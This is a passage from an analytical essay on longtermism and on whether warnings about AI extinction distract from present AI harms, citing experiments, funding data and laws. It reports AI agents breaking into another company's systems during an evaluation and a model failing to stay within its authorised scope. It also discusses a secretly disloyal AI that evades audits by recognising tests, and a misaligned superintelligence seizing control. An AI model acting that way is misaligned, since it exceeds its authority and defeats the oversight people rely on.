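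Many economists would give a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life in 2126 counts for about a seventh of a life today, and one a thousand years from now for about 1 in 400 million. Most philosophers find this hard to justify, because a child's pain matters just as much whatever the date. Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction can have much the same effect even if later lives matter equally. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a discount of about 0.22% a year, applied only because future people may never exist.

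### Does failing to create people harm anyone?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that extra happy lives make the world better, but many people reject this. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist can't miss anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973 as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

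Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future. On a person-affecting view, the main difference between the wars is that the second also kills the remaining 1%. With today's population, that is about 80 million more deaths, compared with about 8 billion in the first war.

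The person-affecting view therefore removes the trillions of lost future lives from the case against extinction. The deaths of people alive today still count, and preventing them could justify a great deal of spending. The view's implications for lock-in depend on how one interprets it. Like the delays in Greaves's example, any major AI policy would change who meets whom, so after a century or two the population would consist entirely of people who wouldn't otherwise have existed. If a dictatorship made life in 2226 much worse than it could have been, though still worth living, the people living under it couldn't say it had made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't have been born.

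| Outcome | Extra happy lives count | Only people who would exist either way count | Each generation counts, whoever is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in 2035 | Bad, mostly because of the lost future | Bad for those alive in 2035 | Bad for those alive in 2035 |
| Dictatorship in 2226, lives still worth living | Bad | Bad for nobody | Bad |
| Billions of miserable lives in 2226 | Bad | Bad, if creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it | Bad |

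It is hard to believe that such an outcome is "bad for nobody". By the same reasoning, a government that buried nuclear waste carelessly would have done nothing bad for anyone in the future, as long as its policy also changed who was born. This is a good reason to prefer the view in the last column, on which lock-in matters about as much as it does to people who want more happy lives, but the end of humanity matters far less. Someone who holds that view should worry more about how well the future goes than about whether humanity survives.

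In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson asks more generally whether anyone can reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, without examining what people can do for the future. He warns that recent attempts may have implications that their supporters wouldn't accept. The nuclear waste example illustrates this danger.

### Crary's criticism

In "The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism" (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary rejects longtermism entirely. She argues that it makes present suffering look trivial and treats threats as technical problems while ignoring the economic and political systems that produce them. She also doubts that anyone can judge what matters by adding up value from a standpoint outside human life. In her view, understanding an injustice requires attention to particular people and their history, which a sum over trillions of imagined lives leaves out.

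The charge about present suffering has some basis. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The arithmetic also supports the charge. If a 0.01-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth 10 billion lives, it is worth more than the lives of everyone now on Earth, and a strict maximiser would have to accept almost any sacrifice to achieve it.

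Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by holding that improving the far future is one key priority, but that nobody may violate people's rights to achieve it. This means giving up the idea that we should always choose the option with the largest number, so Crary's criticism is much more damaging to the strongest forms of longtermism than to moderate ones.

Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett directly answer Crary's complaint about institutions in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Barrett edited with Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. They argue that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individual actions, and that its conflicts with democracy, equality and justice are less clear-cut than they first seem. The chapter shows that longtermists can take political structures seriously, but not that they usually have, and Crary's criticism was partly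 about what they do in practice.

### The "TESCREAL bundle"

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group longtermism with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism. Most of these movements hope that technology will radically improve or replace human beings, while rationalism is concerned with clear reasoning, effective altruism with doing the most good, and longtermism with the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and values, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and inspired the race to build AGI. One link they draw to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

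Their argument combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. Huxley's career is well documented, but it can't show that future people don't matter. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. However, statisticians can test their methods against data, which nobody can do with a vision of utopia. The link to eugenics is therefore a good reason to re-examine particular assumptions, especially about whose lives count as better and who gets to decide. Someone can still accept the case against a permanent dictatorship if they find that it doesn't rely on those assumptions.

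The people in this grouping also disagree widely, so their shared history is little evidence of what any one of them believes now. Some want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while others want governments to stop its development. Thorstad has published some of the most careful criticism of longtermism, but he also co-edited a book on the subject with one of its leading defenders.

Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about what people have done with the ideas. Several founders of leading AI companies took superintelligence seriously long before most researchers did, and some said they were building it partly to make sure it went well. If their work sped up the technology, concern for the long term may have increased the risks that worried them. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose, because engineers can't properly test one that is supposed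 to do everything. People can judge that advice without taking a view on eugenics, and many who fear losing control of AI would agree with it.

Longtermism could also be true and still be dangerous in the wrong hands. A ruler who thinks trillions of lives depend on his decisions could sincerely believe that this justifies silencing anyone who gets in the way. If he were wrong about what is best for the future, AI might help him make the mistake permanent. Longtermists therefore have their own reason to insist that nobody, including them, should have the power to decide the future alone.

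## The objection that long-term concerns distract from present harms

The distraction argument is that discussing distant or existential risks from AI diverts attention and resources from harms that AI causes now. Someone can accept this argument and still believe that future generations matter. The argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it more directly than it can for claims about the value of the far future.

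*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the worry back to at least 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published an article in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research. The worry became much more prominent in 2023. That March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the criticism responded to these events.

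### What the critics say

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) reports that the editors compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" and thought the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes the editorial's further complaints that talk of doomsday fuels a race between countries and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

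Timnit Gebru said in the same month that the warnings came from people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. In a statement quoted by Rappler, she and her colleagues called for attention to those companies' "very real and very present exploitative practices". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch preferred to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, lists wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography among current harms. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told El País in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

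David Thorstad makes this argument on his blog, which he writes partly to change the effective altruism movement from within (*Blog update*, 2024). He thinks tech companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harms they already cause. Politicians can use such talk in the same way to hide their failure to deal with those harms.

The fullest recent restatement comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates and campaigns on automated decisions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously. Their main argument doesn't depend on attention being scarce, and runs roughly as follows:

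1. Longtermists count everyone who might ever live, so even a tiny chance of catastrophe outweighs any harm to people alive now.
2. Rights and dignity have no place in the sum, because nobody can express them as a quantity.
3. So people who reason this way will put present harms second however much money and time they have.

This describes a strict maximiser well. But many people who worry about an AI catastrophe never multiply the harm by the number of future people, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a large effort to prevent one without that step. Loi and colleagues don't show how many funders or officials follow the method they criticise.

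### Four claims in one argument

People who make the distraction argument usually combine four claims: that long-term concerns reduce public attention to present harms, draw money and talented people away from work on them, lead lawmakers to neglect them, and benefit AI companies. Each could be true without the others. For example, a foundation might cut its grants for work on biased hiring software while voters were becoming more worried about it.

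Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table below. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. They then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
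|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly, but academics, politicians and campaigners also take part | Probably not, since executives already had power and resources | It could |
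| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They make a good case that its proponents haven't proved it, but their own evidence is often weak too. ChatGPT probably does explain most of the investment boom, but the $25.2 billion was invested in 2023, when ChatGPT and the warnings were both new, so we can't tell from the total whether the warnings increased investment. Their evidence on executives is mainly the range of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and we can learn little from that about who gets meetings with ministers.

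The analysis of corporate framing relies on two cases. Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and whistleblowers later accused OpenAI of using agreements that kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company can apologise for a faulty product and still prefer politicians to discuss the distant future. It can also silence its employees while its executives talk about extinction. The evidence on law comes mostly from one US state and one presidential order. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

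They reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum, and worry about one AI risk may lead people to notice others. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce that risk.

A harder problem is working out how much attention present harms would have received without talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as such talk spread. This rules out an outright decline, but a proponent of the distraction argument can always reply that interest would otherwise have grown faster. Suppose newspapers published 1,000 articles about AI bias in 2022 and 1,500 in 2023, but would have published 2,000 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction would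 then have reduced coverage by 500 articles, even though coverage rose by half. An experiment can test for this effect because it includes people who didn't hear the warnings.

### Do warnings make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. Another group read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

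Participants then judged various outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome; in the second, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be; and in the third, all three. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings of *immediate* risks, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

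| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

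If the warnings distracted people, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is significant. The other is a fall of 0.42 points, which is in the direction the distraction argument predicts and only just missed significance. But the third experiment had more participants and found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

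The headlines about existential harm raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in the third experiment still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence about how ordinary readers react to a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a person can rate two risks at nine out of ten without choosing between them. The first two experiments also included rankings and a petition for responsible AI development, which gave participants the kind of real choice that critics would most want measured, but the published paper concentrates on the ratings.

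It is weaker still about legislators and funders, who hear such warnings for years from colleagues, lobbyists and staff, and who have fixed amounts of time and money. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes four to superintelligence has six left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about bias as before. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, describes a similar mechanism, in which institutions have limited attention and people take cues from each other about what to notice, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same issue.

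There is little sign that public attention shifted to extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective themes. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and the international summit that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about that risk to do badly.

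Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Grunewald, who used Google data to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" seemed to fall slightly, searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise, and the other ten effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates add only a little to the experiments because they assume that no hidden factor drove several kinds of search at once, which is unlikely.

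### Has the law neglected present harms?

Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks long-term concerns have distracted neither individuals nor the groups that influence policy. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts in Washington, even though they mostly refuse to cooperate.

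His first example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which came a few months after the statement on extinction and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed protections against both present and long-term harms.

The British government's AI Safety Summit fits the distraction argument better than Biden's order, issued days earlier. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally choose global problems, just as climate summits spend little time on habitat loss. That is only partly convincing, since misinformation crosses borders as easily as a dangerous AI model does. At the 2025 summit in Paris, however, policymakers moved away from existential risk.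 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes that change while resources are limited.

The European Union's AI Act is the critics' main legal example. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, notes that a 2021 European Commission document discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

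In 2026 the EU delayed protections against familiar harms but not those aimed partly at catastrophe, which seems to support him. In July it postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which include rules about large-scale risks, began in August as planned.

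The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards for compliance weren't ready, and it also wanted to reduce costs for European business. Companies had lobbied for a delay as well. These reasons had little to do with extinction. The rules for general-purpose models didn't depend on the missing standards, which is a simpler explanation of why they stayed on schedule. The same law also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The 2021 proposal had contained no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers later added them in response to newer concerns and kept the high-risk duties.

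California's record is similar. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. In autumn 2025 he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Within about two weeks he also signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The two 2025 laws had separate causes, since the catastrophic-risk law grew out of the vetoed bill and the chatbot law followed the deaths of teenagers.

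Present harms may still have received less attention than they deserved. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots and another on software that manages workers. But he objected that both were too broad, and that objection and the size of California's technology industry are enough to explain the vetoes without attributing them to talk of extinction.

Funders can also influence policy through the advisers they support. Loi and colleagues point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. A funder concerned about existential risk therefore had a route to an important lawmaker, but showing that this drew attention from present harms would also require knowing what Katz recommended and what the senators would have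 done without him.

### Do AI companies gain?

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who met in New York in 1953 to plan their response to evidence that smoking was harmful. They demanded more research, and other industries copied them. He thinks AI executives have a new tactic of advertising an enormous future danger so that present ones look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. He doubts the executives ever met secretly to plan this, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

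Loi and colleagues add that the story of superintelligence risk costs companies little, because their profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Rules about discrimination or water use, by contrast, cost companies money this year.

The leaders of several of the richest technology companies have dismissed fears about advanced AI, which is odd if such warnings are an effective way to distract from present harms. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company has gained more than almost any other from the AI boom, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. The warnings came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

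A critic could answer that fear of AI is more useful to a start-up that needs money and engineers than to a large company that already has both. Sam Altman's statements fit that pattern. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when governments had begun to consider regulation, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. But he may have changed his mind as he learned more, and his statements alone can't show whether that or self-interest explains the shift.

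Lobbying is better evidence because it shows what companies will pay for. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several new political funds in the United States that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. If companies promoted talk of extinction to escape regulation, the tactic partly backfired, because it led to bills that they then had to fight.

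This does not necessarily refute Kayser-Bril's argument. Companies might welcome vague discussion of the future because it delays rules about the present, yet oppose any specific rule about the future. But the distraction argument can serve companies in the same way. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculation about the future could crowd out present challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about an AI takeover "an absurd use of our time". Both companies build the kind of large model that laws on catastrophic risk would cover.

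In 2023, as Kayser-Bril points out, none of the executives who called for a moratorium had stopped work themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. In September it paused training again, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a product launch costs money, so concern about losing control of AI now has a short-term cost for companies.

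The pauses are not evidence of why executives talked about extinction three years earlier. OpenAI was also responding to real break-ins, which expose it to lawsuits and investigations like any other company whose product causes damage. Companies plainly gain from some talk about the distant future, particularly when it leads to voluntary rules. But the evidence that they invented or sustain the concern for that reason is weak, and many people who share the concern have no commercial interest in it.

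### Where the money and people go

The claim about money is the easiest to state and has the least research behind it. Undark argues directly that money and attention are finite, so putting speculative risks ahead of concrete harms leaves less of both for addressing those harms. The 2023 statement seemed to concede this by using the word "priority".

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure comes from an overview published in 2023, so it is now old. It does suggest a large imbalance. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms, gave far smaller grants to the best-known organisations in that field. Three of these organisations received grants from the same funder both before and after the warnings of 2023, according to the figures Grunewald collected:

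| Recipient | Funder | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three increased, but the table leaves out grants that had no successor by the end of 2023. Across all their grants to these organisations, the two foundations promised $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. This 7% rise was less than inflation over the same period, while spending on AI itself grew several times over. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say how quickly they would spend it.

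So AI ethics wasn't losing its funding, at least in the first months. The $336 million doesn't show whether the field received less than it otherwise would have. Open Philanthropy's donors also pay for malaria nets and pandemic research. If they had never heard of AI risk, they might have bought more nets instead of paying for audits of hiring software. Someone who wants more help for people alive today could still regret the spending on AI risk, but that money would have come from global health rather than AI ethics.

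The evidence that long-term concerns draw people away from work on present harms is even weaker. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on a single day in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. Two companies' vacancies on one day don't show a trend, or where the people hired to study the speculative dangers would otherwise have worked. A specialist in how neural networks represent goals, for example, might never have considered a career in discrimination law.

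Foundations could settle much of the dispute over funding by publishing how their spending on each kind of AI risk has changed since 2020, along with the proposals they turned down. If programme officers had rejected good projects on bias because the money went to alignment, their records would show it. Journalists would find this harder to trace than a postponed law, because a grant that was never made usually leaves no public record.

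### Would some distraction be worth it?

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answers *Nature* differently. He and the historian Matthew Connelly first replied in July 2023, in *Nature and the Machines*, and he developed the argument in the 2024 paper. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

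Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials reacted with disdain, and managers at the engineers' company overruled the warning. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors made a similar mistake when they dismissed warnings from leading AI researchers as "fearmongering" and questioned their motives, without comparable expertise to show that the researchers were wrong.

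Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough standard, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, which is 500,000 times that rate. Even if the researchers overstated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times the aviation rate. Price adds that the usual worry about tiny probabilities of vast disasters therefore doesn't apply here.

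Price's reply works well against anyone who wants the subject dropped altogether, but less well against someone who only wants it to get less attention. The principle can be used to judge whether a risk is worth taking seriously, but not how many hearings, grants or newspaper articles it should get. A risk can be well worth studying even though the thousandth article about it does little good. Price recognises that resources are limited, but he calls the quarrel between the two camps itself an unnecessary distraction and wants one community to work on near and distant risks together.

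Much of that disagreement is about how large the risk is. Mitchell told El País that the claim that AI could destroy humanity is "very unlikely and speculative", so for her almost any attention to it is wasted. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would accept a good deal of distraction to reduce it. The two could agree on all the facts about funding, laws and news coverage since 2023 and still disagree about whether the attention was a mistake.

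## Where present and long-term concerns meet and where they compete

Several researchers argue that nobody has to choose between present and long-term concerns. Two people can support the same law, for example, even if they disagree about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. The researchers' claims are about research, policy, ways of comparing risks, and cause and effect, and someone can accept one of them without the others.

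### Shared problems without shared reasons

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people wrongly see the two sets of issues as disconnected. In their view, researchers concerned with the long term should follow work on problems like privacy and bias, because the resulting policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes. Researchers concerned with present harms could use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans. A Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, suggests that more people should study the next 5 to 15 years to ease the Collingridge dilemma.

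AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Research topics overlap more. Of authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, though a single keyword from the other field was enough to count.

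Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score papers on how they treat the other field. It put 95.4% under "disengagement" and only 59 papers under "critical bridging", which means looking for joint work while being open about disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't show that it was deliberate. Superintelligence may be irrelevant to a paper on bias in medical scans, for example. Only 32 papers fell under "radical confrontation", so indifference seems more typical than hostility.

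Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, focus more on laws than on joint papers. They borrow the idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement* from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They think such agreements are appropriate when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. In AI policy, one person might want to restrict software that secretly manipulates citizens because it violates their autonomy today, and another because it could help a future regime lock in its values.

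They suggest three other areas for agreement: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, rules on military AI, and protection of public debate from disinformation. They also warn that politicians may treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who agreed on specific policy goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. But the US and Soviet governments also had to want the treaty, so the scientists' unity was at most part of the explanation.

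Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. Agreeing early on one policy might also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. And the sides might agree only on something too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as that companies should develop AI "responsibly".

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose using the same method to compare short- and long-term risks. Companies often place risks on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate each one, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can prepare for a spill next month while planning for the day its whole business becomes unviable. Similarly, a government could act against biased software and take proportionate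 steps against runaway AI.

This would help people see exactly where they disagree, but it can't tell them where to put extinction on the grid.

### How current AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe

Causal links between present and long-term harms would give both camps a reason to work on the same problem. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) look for such links without assuming AGI. A *risk factor* makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. For example, an AI arms race could raise the chance of nuclear war, and social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could weaken the response to a pandemic.

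In their diagram of these routes, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one, a stable repressive regime. They tentatively infer that tension between states deserves more research, but call such conclusions "speculative at best". This caution is sensible, because one very likely route can matter more than five unlikely ones.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further by arguing that ordinary AI harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. She contrasts two hypotheses:

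- **Decisive risk.** An abrupt event, such as a misaligned superintelligence seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
- **Accumulative risk.** Many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

The second differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence while the economy keeps growing.

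### Following one chain

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Its main links are below, along with the evidence that each would need.

1. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have damaged public trust, and criminals control large networks of hijacked household devices. Employment records, repeated surveys of trust and counts of hijacked devices could show whether the world is heading this way.
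2. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Security tests could show how much AI helps attackers get into grid controls, and whether distant grids share the same weaknesses.
3. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI has already made unstable. Past power cuts and simulations could show whether backup power and trading halts would contain the damage.
4. People riot, and the falsehoods they already believe make it harder to restore order. Researchers could compare how high-trust and low-trust places recovered from similar disasters. Experiments on AI persuasion offer limited support here, because most of the effects faded within months.
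5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Historians could count how often disasters have led to war, and how often they have led rivals to help each other.
6. Civilisation never recovers. This needs a reason why survivors couldn't rebuild power grids, farms and governments even after several centuries.

The last link is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections also help with recovery, since a region that still has electricity can send engineers and food to one that doesn't.

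Like Hanson's scenario about ems, this story becomes less likely with each added link. If each of the six links has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is only 1.6%. The real probabilities could be much lower, especially for the last link, and nobody has measured them. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to build models of these feedbacks and validate them against history and experiments.

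A low figure for one chain doesn't show that accumulative risk is negligible, because other chains could lead to collapse. The same arithmetic supports her main point in one respect. If better security, more trust and a stronger economy cut each link from 50% to 40%, the chance of the whole chain would fall by about three-quarters, to 0.4%. Moderate progress on several ordinary problems could therefore greatly reduce an accumulative risk, though it might do little about a superintelligence that nobody could control.

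### Three policies that might serve both

Incident reporting, independent audits and limits on biometric surveillance are good tests of whether present and long-term concerns lead to the same policies. Biometric surveillance means identifying or tracking people by their faces, voices or other physical features.

| Policy | Present harms it could reduce | Long-term impacts it could affect |
|---|---|---|
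| Incident reporting | Medical errors, unsafe chatbots, wrongful arrests | Loss of control that begins with smaller failures; accumulative collapse |
| Independent audits | Discrimination in hiring and lending, privacy breaches | Engineered pandemics; power grabs through secretly disloyal AI |
| Limits on biometric surveillance | Wrongful arrests, loss of privacy, persecution of minorities | Lock-in of a repressive regime |

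**Incident reporting** works best for problems that are too rare for any one organisation to notice. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same diagnostic software, and each year it wrongly clears one seriously ill patient at each hospital. Each hospital might blame bad luck, but a national office that received reports of even a tenth of the cases would see 20 a year. An office that collected reports from hospitals, banks and power companies could also look for the kind of accumulating damage Kasirzadeh describes.

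The definition of an incident determines whom the policy helps. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, so it would do little for someone unfairly rejected by a small company's hiring software. A regulator that judges companies by how few incidents they report will repeat the mistake of the city that trained its AI police on reported crime. No reporting system can give warning of a catastrophe that has no smaller precedents.

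**Independent audits** need some of the same things whatever harm they look for, including access to the system, protection from pressure and the right to publish unfavorable results. Sætra and Danaher mention audits as an area where even hostile camps might cooperate. But the tests can be very different. To check hiring software for bias, an auditor can give it 1,000 equally qualified men and 1,000 equally qualified women. If it rejects 200 of the men and 300 of the women, the company would need to explain the difference.

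It's much harder to find a secret loyalty that affects one task in 100,000. An auditor who ran 10,000 random tests would have about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, and less if the system could recognise a test. Looking inside the system might help. Kasirzadeh notes that work on making AI decisions understandable began with social risks and has developed into methods aimed at existential ones. For now, a clean audit is better evidence that software treats men and women equally than that it has no secret loyalty.

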